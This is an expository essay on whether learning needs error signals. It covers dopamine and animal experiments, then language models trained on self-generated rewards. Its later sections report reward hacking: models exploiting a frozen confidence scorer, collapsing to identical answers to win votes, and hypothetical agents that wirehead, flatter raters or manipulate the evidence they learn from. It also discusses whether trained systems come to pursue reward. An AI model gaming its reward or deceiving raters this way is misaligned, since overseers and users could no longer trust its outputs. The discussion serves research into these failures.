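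Another 2026 paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, reports that the amount animals learn from each reward rises in proportion to the time between rewards. If 100 rewards a minute apart teach an association, 10 rewards ten minutes apart should do so just as well. The total training time needed for learning stayed about the same when the number of rewards varied 20-fold, and dopamine responses followed the same rule. A temporal-difference learner with a fixed step size would learn far less from 10 rewards than from 100. The retrospective model predicts the rule, while a temporal-difference model reproduces it only if its step size is made to depend on the time between rewards. The result therefore favours retrospective learning without ruling out prediction errors.

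Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, concluded that dopamine has another role, which is to set how fast an animal learns from its actions. They trained inexperienced mice to expect a reward shortly after a cue, and recorded their face and body movements as they learned. Differences in the mice's early dopamine responses to reward were related to the behaviour they later developed, but not to how a signal of the cue's value emerged. Changing dopamine by realistic amounts also had several effects that didn't fit value learning.

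A learning rate affects only the size of each correction, whereas an error also affects its direction. So if dopamine sets only the learning rate, some other signal in the mouse's brain must set the direction, and researchers would not find the error in dopamine.

### Learning without the expected reward

The argument over whether animals need rewards to learn predates these recordings. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a complicated maze once a day. Some rats always found food at the end and steadily made fewer wrong turns. Others never found any and improved only slightly. A third group found nothing for ten days and food from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food.

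The rats had evidently learned the layout earlier but had no reason to use it, which Tolman called latent learning. A reward prediction error about food can't explain what they learned in the first ten days, because there was no food to expect or receive. Sensory prediction errors could still have driven the learning, since a rat that turns left may be surprised to find a dead end. The experiments with neutral cues suggest that dopamine could carry such errors. Leaving the maze each day might also have been a mild reward. The results count against the view that food has to drive the learning, but they don't show that the rats learned without any error signal.

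Removing dopamine seems to offer a stronger test. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* recounts how Zhou and Palmiter bred mice without the gene for an enzyme needed to make dopamine. The mice stop eating enough and die at about three weeks, but they eat normally on L-DOPA, a drug that restores dopamine in the striatum to about a tenth of its usual level. In 2005, Siobhan Robinson and colleagues tested such mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Some ran the maze without dopamine, on caffeine that made them active enough to take part. When the researchers later restored their dopamine, these mice behaved as though they already knew where the food was.

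The mice apparently needed dopamine more to go after food than to learn where it was. *Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine* reports a different result from a milder manipulation. Mice whose dopamine neurons lacked a protein involved in releasing dopamine were slow to learn which arm held the food. Bursts of dopamine may therefore speed up learning that can also happen without them, although poor motivation might also explain the delay.

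Neither experiment shows whether learning requires some kind of error signal. Animals often have more than one way of solving a maze. The review *Place vs. Response Learning* describes rats that could find food either by remembering its location or by repeating a particular turn. It reports that after researchers depleted dopamine and related chemicals in the hippocampus, the rats mostly used the turn. A mouse without dopamine might likewise fall back on a signal in another part of the brain. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove every signal that could do the same job, and they don't have a complete list.

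### Rats that start to want salt

Animals can also start wanting something without first finding that it is better than expected. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a metal lever would appear just before an intensely salty liquid entered their mouths. The rats disliked the liquid and learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, a state they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, although they had tasted the salt only when it was unpleasant.

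A simple temporal-difference learner couldn't do this. It would have stored a negative value for the lever and kept that value until the lever led to a pleasant taste. The rats must have combined what they had learned about the lever with the current state of their bodies. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that hunger and thirst affect how strongly learned cues attract an animal, just as they affect the pleasure of food and water.

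A mismatch between the body's state and its goal is a natural explanation for salt appetite. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this appetite by adding a measure of the body's distance from its set point to an ordinary reinforcement learner. Suppose the set point is 10 units of sodium and a mouthful of salt adds 3. The mouthful moves a rat with 10 units 3 units away from the set point, but moves a rat with 4 units 3 units closer to it. If the rat remembers that a lever leads to salt, it can work out this difference before tasting any.

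Dopamine neurons' responses change with the animal's needs. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty taste reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons when the rats had normal sodium levels, but caused bursts larger than those for sucrose when the rats were short of sodium. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that food cues triggered less dopamine release after male rats had eaten their fill. The drop was immediate, before the rats had experienced the cue with food they no longer wanted. If dopamine carries a reward prediction error in these cases, the brain must be using the animal's present needs to compute the reward.

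The salt experiment supports the view that motivation depends on what the body lacks, but the rat may not represent its set point, the amount of sodium it ought to have. Low sodium causes the body to release hormones, and these could make salt attractive directly. A physiologist could then describe a gap between the rat's sodium level and its set point even if no part of its brain compared the two. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to change the set point without changing the sodium level or the hormones.

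### Single events and single cells

Some changes in the brain happen too quickly to depend on repeated correction. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported experiments on cells in the hippocampus that fire when a mouse is in a particular place. As a mouse ran on a treadmill, they used an electrode to raise one cell's voltage and hold it there briefly. Doing this once could be enough to make the cell fire at the same place on later laps. The voltage rise strengthened connections that had been active up to several seconds before or after it, whereas the usual Hebbian rule requires the sending and receiving cells to be active at the same time.

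Nothing in this process obviously compares a prediction with a result. The cell strengthens whichever connections were active around the time of the event. But the experimenters chose when the event happened. Normally, signals from elsewhere in the brain help to trigger the event, and those signals could depend on surprise or reward. Stimulation shows that the event can make a cell store a place without a correction, but it doesn't show what normally determines which places the brain stores.

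Organisms without a brain can also change with experience. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when tapped, but does so less often if harmless taps continue. In 2016, Romain Boisseau and colleagues found a comparable effect in a slime mould, which is also a single cell. To reach food, it had to cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine. It crossed slowly at first, but after several days it crossed almost as fast as slime moulds on a clean bridge. A slime mould that had got used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, so it hadn't simply become tired or less sensitive to everything.

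Habituation might involve an error signal. The cell could store an expected strength for each tap and respond to the difference, raising its expectation by a fifth of that difference every time. It could also have receptors, a fifth of which switch off with each tap. For taps of strength 1, both mechanisms give responses of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, so a fading response doesn't show which one the cell uses. They differ only if the fourth tap changes:

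| Fourth tap | Response from a stored expectation | Response from receptors that switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Same strength | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Twice as strong | 1.51 | 1.02 |
| Missing | −0.49 | 0 |

If a cell reacted to the missing tap, its response would be hard to explain without a stored expectation. If it didn't react, it could be changing its behaviour without making a comparison, as a snail might when it stops withdrawing from a harmless touch. The slime mould can tell quinine from caffeine, but this doesn't show whether it makes a comparison, because it could have separate receptors for the two substances.

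## Experiments in which language models learn from their own signals

Researchers can read the program that trains a language model, see each comparison it makes, and remove one, whereas they can't list every signal in a mouse's brain. Since 2025, several groups have removed the correct answers from training and used a self-generated reward instead, which the training program computes from the model's own outputs or confidence. The models still often improved, at least for a while.

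### Where the usual signals come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Nobody has to label the text, but the training program still computes the error by comparing the model's prediction with an outside standard, the word that came next in the text.

Developers usually go on to train the model with rewards. In one method, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. In another, a program checks each response, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running code against tests. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that both methods are expensive. The first needs many human judgements, and the second needs correct solutions or tests, which many tasks don't have.

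Many of the experiments use GRPO, one of the methods that Qiu and colleagues compared with evolution strategies. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and a checker gives a reward of 1 to the two right answers and 0 to the six wrong ones. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, giving +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are wrong, the model is as far as it can be from answering correctly, but every difference is 0 and the rewards don't change the weights. So even with a checker, GRPO learns from the difference between each answer's reward and the average, which is not the same as a goal mismatch.

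### Voting on the answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with a vote. The model answered each question 64 times, and the program took the most common final answer as its estimate of the correct one. Responses with that answer got a reward of 1 and the rest got 0. The program used 32 of the responses to update the model with GRPO, then held new votes with the updated model.

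The questions came from the tests themselves, without the answers. AIME 2024 and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
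| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | AIME 2024 | 0.8 | 0 |

On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes worked almost as well as training it on the correct answers. A smaller Qwen model trained on the AMC questions, and its final average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of the initial majority votes that supplied its first rewards.

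Wrong votes also did less harm than one might expect. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37 per cent of the questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards matched those a checker would have given. A wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the winning answer, even if that answer is also wrong, and the model's wrong answers varied so much that the most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of responses.

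Having 92 per cent of rewards accurate does not guarantee that an update favours the correct answer. Suppose that, among 64 responses, a wrong answer wins with 11 votes, the correct answer gets 3, and the other 50 responses are all wrong in different ways. Those 50 get the right reward, so 78 per cent of the rewards are accurate. But only the winning wrong answer gets a positive reward, so the update makes it more likely and the correct answer less likely.

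### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a shop raises the price of a £100 jacket by 20 per cent and then cuts the new price by 20 per cent. The jacket now costs £96, because the cut applies to £120. Asked for the final price, a model answers £100 in 50 per cent of its responses, £96 in 30 per cent and £104 in 20 per cent. For simplicity, assume that each round of training doubles the weight of the most common answer and then rescales all three weights to add up to 1.

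| Round | £100 | £96 (correct) | £104 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The reward nearly doubles while accuracy falls from 30 per cent to about 4. With a checker, the same rule would double the weight of the correct answer, £96, each time and raise accuracy to 87 per cent. Voting would work just as well if £96 had started slightly ahead. With starting weights of 40 per cent for £96, 35 for £100 and 25 for £104, four rounds of voting would raise accuracy to 91 per cent.

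*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result, in which training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1 whether or not that answer is correct. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting also discards information, because the winning responses get the same reward after a vote of 33 to 31 as after a unanimous one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking popular answers with external tools. A calculator would be enough to check the jacket example, but the signal would then no longer come from the model alone.

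The example treats one question in isolation, but a real model uses the same weights for every question. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training on a small set of questions can improve a model's reasoning even when its preferred answers to all of them are wrong. Perhaps this training also strengthens habits, such as setting out each step, that help with other questions.

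### Rewarding confidence

Zhao and colleagues used the model's own confidence as the reward. Before each word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and their measure, self-certainty, is higher when those probabilities are further from equal. If the vocabulary has V words and word j has probability p(j), the score at one position is

−(1/V) Σ ln(V × p(j)),

and the response's reward is the average over all its positions. With a vocabulary of four words, equal probabilities give a score of 0. If one word has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the score is 0.43, and with 0.97 and 0.01 it is 2.08. The score is the same whichever word the model favours, so it contains no information about whether that word is right.

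The researchers trained two small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote seven solutions, and GRPO compared the solutions' confidence scores. The table gives the larger model's percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests and two tests involving code.

| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
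| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding confidence worked slightly less well than rewarding correct answers on mathematics but better on code, which the model hadn't practised. The confidence reward covers every word of a response instead of only its final answer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this encourages the model to explain its steps. The smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent. That model at first answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give a readable answer.

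The results depended on which network measured the confidence. When the scorer was a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned to exploit it after about 100 updates. It ended its responses with a second problem that it had already solved, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model.

### Labels that predict one another

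Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency across a whole set of examples. The model had to label statements as true or false, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. A search program tried to find the labelling with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the labels. The number α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as correct.

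The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. At each step, it picks an example, adds the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model further on the finished labels as if they were correct.

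On GSM8K solutions, a Llama model trained on its own labels reached 77.0 per cent accuracy, against 78.1 for the same model trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0. On a task about which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, the model reached 68.0 per cent with its own labels and 65.5 with labels from human annotators. The model's own labels also gave better results than correct labels that the researchers had randomly corrupted to the same level of accuracy, so accuracy alone didn't explain why they worked so well.

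Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used the labels to train a reward model, then used that model's scores to train the assistant. On average, the assistant's scores from another reward model matched those of an assistant trained on human labels, though they were higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The method failed on a task they designed to be impossible for it, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance because its judgment of a poem's quality did not depend on whether the poem mentioned the sun.

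This method resembles Petersen's coherence model, which also searches for a set of accepted and rejected thoughts that fit together. It also has a similar weakness, because giving every example the same label makes the labels easy to predict. Without the rule against contradictions, the search almost always did this on the helpfulness task. In Petersen's model, the defaults prevent this kind of shortcut.

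Even with the rule, consistency alone can't distinguish a good labelling from its opposite. Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements, including "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty", where reversing all the labels would create no contradictions. The model's existing association of "harmless" with honesty favours the intended labelling. An earlier method, which looked for consistent patterns in a model's internal activity, couldn't determine which direction meant "true", and Erin's monitor has the same gap.

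### What prolonged training does

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using votes among its own answers in place of correct answers. On two of the sets, its best accuracy on separate test questions roughly matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On the hardest set, which had more than 17,000 problems, its accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving slowly.

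The fall coincided with a sudden rise in the reward. By the end, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This is ideal for winning votes, because identical answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. That works, but it reintroduces an outside check in a different role.

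*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a milder case. After 846 updates, a Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses got full reward because all the other responses ended in 0 too. The model could still solve these problems, but it no longer used the results in its final answers.

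Confidence rewards have a similar problem. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared self-certainty with two other measures and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding any of them makes a model's outputs less varied. In their experiments, accuracy usually rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level, though Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. Words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during training, perhaps because discouraging uncertainty also makes a model less likely to reconsider what it has written.

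Later experiments broadly confirm this pattern. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that three other Qwen models declined sharply when trained with rewards from voting, but not when the vote on each question determined the rewards for a rephrased version of it, and vice versa. He et al. found that every self-generated reward they tested eventually caused a decline, and that the timing depended more on the original model than on the method. They use the number of updates before collapse to predict how well a model will respond to ordinary reward training. In preliminary experiments, models improved more steadily when rewards were based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

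### Agreement without a goal

All these signals compare something, but most of them compare one output with another. None of the three self-generated ones measures a goal mismatch.

| Signal | What the program compares | How a model can score well without being right |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | An answer with the correct answer | Exploit a fault in the checker |
| Majority vote | An answer with the model's other answers | Give the same answer to every question |
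| Confidence | The model's word probabilities with equal ones | Add text that is easy to predict |
| Predictability of labels | Each label with the one the others suggest | Give every example the same label |

Petersen's measure would compare a belief that the jacket costs £100 with a desire about it, such as to buy it for less than £98. The vote compares "£100" only with other answers to the same question. When a model ends up answering 0 to everything, its answers have come to fit one another rather than a desire, although the result looks like wishful thinking.

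Any goal of agreement implicit in the training program lies entirely in how the system reacts to the signal, as with the mouse that drew its turns from a bag of tokens. An engineer could use the same comparison to reward the least common answer, and the model would then learn to disagree with itself. The program that reacts to the signal is also outside the network.

### Improvement from random rewards

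In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models rewards unrelated to whether their answers were correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, with five kinds of reward.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
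| Nothing: each response had a 1 in 2 chance | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when the rewards were random or incorrect. Shao and colleagues also often found no improvement in these families with the voting method of Zuo and colleagues, who had reported clear gains with Llama. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards made their own model collapse. So the effect occurs in some settings but isn't a general property of language models.

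Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model reasoned by writing computer code more often after training, even though it can't run the code. The share of its answers that used code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. If those two accuracy rates had stayed the same, using code in 90 per cent of answers would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4 to 57.6 per cent, a gain of about 8 points. Using it in every answer would have added 11.5 points. Writing code more often therefore can't account for the whole 21.4-point gain, and the model's answers must also have improved in other ways.

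Random rewards shouldn't push a model in any direction on average, because each response is as likely to get a high reward as a low one. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a limit that GRPO places on how far an update can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. A word with a probability of 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72 but can't reach the upper one at 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit can therefore block downward pushes on a common word but not upward ones, so random pushes tend to make the word more common. The model improves if its common habits happen to be good. When every response got a reward of 0, there were no pushes and the model didn't change.

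Writing code can't be the only such habit, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random or incorrect rewards helped a Llama model that almost never wrote code on two kinds of reasoning task. Another possible explanation for the gains is contamination, meaning that the pretraining text already contained test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes such results unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorised answers inside the model. However, the 2026 paper assumes much of what it needs to show, because it counts a question as leaked whenever the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards.

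Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is consistent with the models having memorised older test questions, though the AIME 2025 questions may also be harder. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that it describes as free of overlap with Qwen's, and concludes that random rewards mainly change how varied the outputs are. Memorisation and the limit on updates may both contribute.

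These experiments resemble Petersen's example of cosmic rays that happen to improve his thinking. The rewards are arbitrary, and he would probably deny that the model had learned from them. But the training rule systematically strengthens what the model already tends to do, so the improvement isn't pure luck. The model improves lastingly without any feedback on its performance.

### Teaching or bringing out

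If nothing outside the model checks its answers, the only new information in training comes from the questions, the random choices made in sampling, and the design of the training rule. Such training can't teach the model a fact that doesn't follow from what it already has. In chess self-play, by contrast, the rules of the game determine who won, so a player can learn from the result that a favourite opening is bad.

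*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. It defines coherence as the probability the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of behaviours taken together, and proves that improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates well the process that produced the data. The most coherent set also has the shortest description in terms of the pretrained model, which resembles the account of coherence Petersen now favours. The final stage of training uses no labels, but under the theory the whole process is partly supervised because of the earlier stages.

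Some of the reported gains are also less impressive than they look. Before training with votes, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3 per cent of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was limiting its scores. After training, it solved 71.2 and 39.2 per cent, and its responses to the easiest problems were about a quarter as long as before. It had probably learned to stop once it had an answer. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute most of the early improvement from confidence rewards to better instruction-following. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies, which can make gains look larger than they are.

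But bringing out existing knowledge can produce abilities that the model didn't show before. A student who compares two attempts at a problem may settle on an answer that neither attempt made certain, and can then use the method on other problems. In the experiments by Zuo and colleagues, models also improved on tests whose questions they hadn't trained on. One model that had already had extensive reasoning training went from 51.7 to 69.2 per cent on AIME 2024. That gain is harder to explain as learning to follow instructions, though the test has only 30 questions.

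*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training with rewards from a checker changes the distribution of final outputs without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. An accurate outside signal may therefore also work largely by bringing out what the model learned in pretraining. It differs in that it can favour a rare correct answer over a common wrong one, as with the jacket. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

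### Learning within a prompt

A language model can also adapt without changing its weights. If a prompt contains examples in which 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6, followed by the number 4, the model will probably answer 12. The examples change its behaviour, although no training program is computing a loss or a reward. The change disappears when the prompt is removed, so it counts as learning only if "lasting" can mean lasting for the rest of a conversation. In that case, it might be a counterexample to the claim that learning needs an error signal.

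One reply is that the network corrects errors internally. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified version of the attention layers in language models could perform the same calculation as a step of gradient descent. If the examples pair the inputs 1 and 2 with the answers 3 and 6, and the new input is 4, the layer multiplies each example's input by the new input to get 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8. It multiplies each answer by the matching number, adds the results to get 3 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 60, and multiplies by a step size of 0.2 to get 12. A step of gradient descent with the same step size would change a weight from 0 to 3, which gives the same answer, 3 × 4 = 12.

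The layer doesn't need to subtract anything in that first step. Since a weight of 0 predicts 0, each error equals the example's answer, and the weight change is the same as in Hebbian learning. Later steps differ from Hebbian learning because, in von Oswald's construction, further layers subtract the current prediction from each answer and work on what remains. A deep network of this kind would have an error signal in its temporary activity even while its weights stayed the same. Small networks that the researchers trained on such problems also behaved much like gradient descent.

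Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected in 2023 that the earlier results don't show what ordinary language models do. Those results relied on specially constructed weights or on networks trained only for this kind of problem, whereas language models learn from natural text. When Shen and colleagues compared learning from a prompt with actual gradient descent in a Llama model, the two differed in how they changed the model's outputs and in how much the order of the examples mattered.

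In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones often reduced accuracy only slightly. This suggests that examples sometimes just indicate which task the model should perform. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jerry Wei and colleagues later found that larger models could follow reversed labels.

Explicit feedback in a prompt gives a similarly mixed result. *TR-ICRL* (2026) told a Qwen model whether its answers were right, as judged by majority vote, and compared this feedback with misleading messages. The vote-based feedback worked better, but the model still did better with misleading messages than it did untreated. On hard questions that the model nearly always got wrong, any message saying it was wrong was usually true, and may have prompted it to try another approach.

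Petersen could reply that pretraining prepared the model to adapt in these ways, much as evolution prepared a gosling to imprint. Pretraining used an error signal, which explains where the ability came from but not how the model uses it on a new prompt. To show that adaptation within a prompt depends on error correction, researchers would have to find activity in the model that tracks the difference between its current prediction and an example's answer, and show that suppressing that activity stops the model from adapting.

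## Whether trained systems come to pursue their own error signal

A system can learn from a reward without wanting it. Suppose a supervisor trains a litter-picking robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. Each press changes the robot by making it more likely to repeat what it just did. The robot might also represent the reward, for example by predicting a press as it approaches a bin. And it might want the reward, in which case it would prefer a button press to a clean park if it could have only one.

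A system trained on an error signal might not represent that signal, and even if it does, it might not pursue it. In the GRPO experiments, the training program used each reward to adjust the network's weights but never gave the network the reward as an input, so the network did not necessarily represent it. A temporal-difference learner does represent reward, because its value estimates predict it, but it can predict reward without wanting it, just as a person can predict rain without wanting it. Even if Petersen is right that an error signal implicitly contains a goal, that goal might belong to the training program rather than the network.

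### The case for wireheading

Wireheading means raising one's reward by interfering with the reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track. The name comes from experiments that ran electric current into the reward centres of animals' brains. James Olds described one in 1958 in which rats pressed a lever for 24 hours to receive the current, without stopping to eat or drink, until they collapsed.

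Petersen reports Bostrom's argument that a clever reinforcement learner would do something similar. The machine rewarded for seeing piles of paperclips could tape a sharp picture of them over its camera. If it understood its own design, it could bypass the camera and feed in the image data directly. Petersen treats this as an extreme form of wishful thinking. He doesn't find it far-fetched, since evolution made orgasm a reward for reproductive behaviour and people have found ways to get it without reproducing.

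The argument assumes that the machine understands how its reward is produced and chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward. Bostrom seems to prefer a design to which the second assumption doesn't apply. A "utility agent", which Petersen traces to a 2012 proposal by Hibbard, has one part that estimates what the world is like and another that scores possible worlds. Suppose a machine can spend an hour either bending wire into 100 paperclips or taping up a picture of 10,000 paperclips in front of its camera. A machine that maximises reward based on its camera image would choose the picture, but a utility agent that scores worlds by how many paperclips they contain would make the paperclips, because the picture adds none.

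Robert Nozick's experience machine would give people the most pleasant delusions but make them useless to the real world. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter wrote that a reinforcement learner would enter the machine but a utility agent wouldn't. Petersen adds that this is only generally true, because someone could design a utility agent that valued being in the machine.

Petersen suspects that utility agents would have their own version of the problem. No agent can track every detail of the world, so agents have to group things under concepts such as "paperclip", and a good agent would learn which concepts to use. But if it judges concepts by how well they help it achieve its goals, it might learn ones that only make its goals look achieved. For example, if the machine's concept of a paperclip became loose enough to include pictures of paperclips, it could make 10,000 paperclips an hour by its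 own count, instead of 100.

The severity of the danger Petersen describes depends on what changes the agent's concepts. An agent that uses its present concept to judge whether to adopt the looser one should refuse, because it can foresee that it would stop making paperclips. But if a separate process adjusts the concepts and favours those that produce high scores, the agent never makes that judgement. The danger is therefore greatest for systems whose concepts change through training, including neural networks.

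An agent that learns what to value can also cheat by manipulating the evidence it learns from. Everitt and Hutter proposed a hybrid agent that uses rewards as evidence about its utility function. They showed that the standard form of this agent would have an incentive to steer the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Bostrom's agent with the sealed envelope, for instance, might consult only people who think the envelope contains the instruction "do nothing". Everitt and Hutter suggested a fix but weren't sure how generally it would work, and Petersen shares their doubts.

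### Reward as a cause of habits

The main argument on the other side is that training doesn't usually make a system choose actions for the sake of reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls reward a "cognition-updater" because it strengthens whatever led to it. He limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO that adjust a policy directly. Each press of the reward button trains the litter robot in habits such as grabbing litter in the middle of its view. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it will understand that doing so would train it to press more often. But this gives it no reason to press, because it has learned to deal with litter.

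Turner disputes the common reply that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects systems that get a lot of it. He argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a certain object, the only red one in the room, it might be pursuing the reward, that object or anything red. He also points out that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making them pursue it above everything else.

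Some theorems do guarantee that a reinforcement learner will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but they require it to take account of every possibility. As Turner puts it, such a learner would have to cross the world to take cocaine if that brought the most reward. Real learners explore much less. Suppose the robot bins litter half the time for a reward of 1, presses its own button once in every 1,000 choices for a reward of 10, and otherwise does nothing for a reward of 0. Its average reward is 0.51. If the policy has a separate parameter for each action, REINFORCE's average push towards an action is that action's probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average:

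- binning litter: 0.5 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.245
- pressing the button: 0.001 × (10 − 0.51) = 0.0095

Training pushes the robot towards binning litter about 26 times as strongly as towards pressing the button, although the button gives ten times as much reward. But it still pushes the robot towards the button, so with enough training the robot would press it more and more. Only a robot that never pressed the button would get no push towards it. Turner accepts that early accidents could teach a system to press the button, and recommends keeping it out of reach until the system can foresee what pressing it would do.

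Critics of the essay objected that reward and the intended task rarely match perfectly. Suppose people rate a model's answers, and for 5 questions in 100 they prefer a pleasing mistake to the truth. A model that always tells the truth gets 95 good ratings, and one that works out what the raters will like gets 100. Training should gradually favour the second. Defenders replied that training can favour a policy with slightly lower reward for other reasons, such as which habits the model learned first. They also suggested that a system already committed to its task might avoid situations where the reward would change its values, much as people avoid addictive drugs. This second reply seems weaker for a model trained on human ratings, because the model can't choose which questions the raters will get wrong.

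Another difficulty is that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since said that he now considers reward-seeking more likely, partly because a pretrained model may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He still expects that ordinary training won't produce a system that pursues the signal for its own sake.

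*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 post, agrees with Turner's two main claims but prefers a narrower wording. The researchers in its title build the systems and do aim for high reward. If they discard methods that lead to low rewards, they add a second round of selection on top of training. This makes high-scoring systems more common, but it does not show whether those systems pursue the score.

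### A process that edits desires

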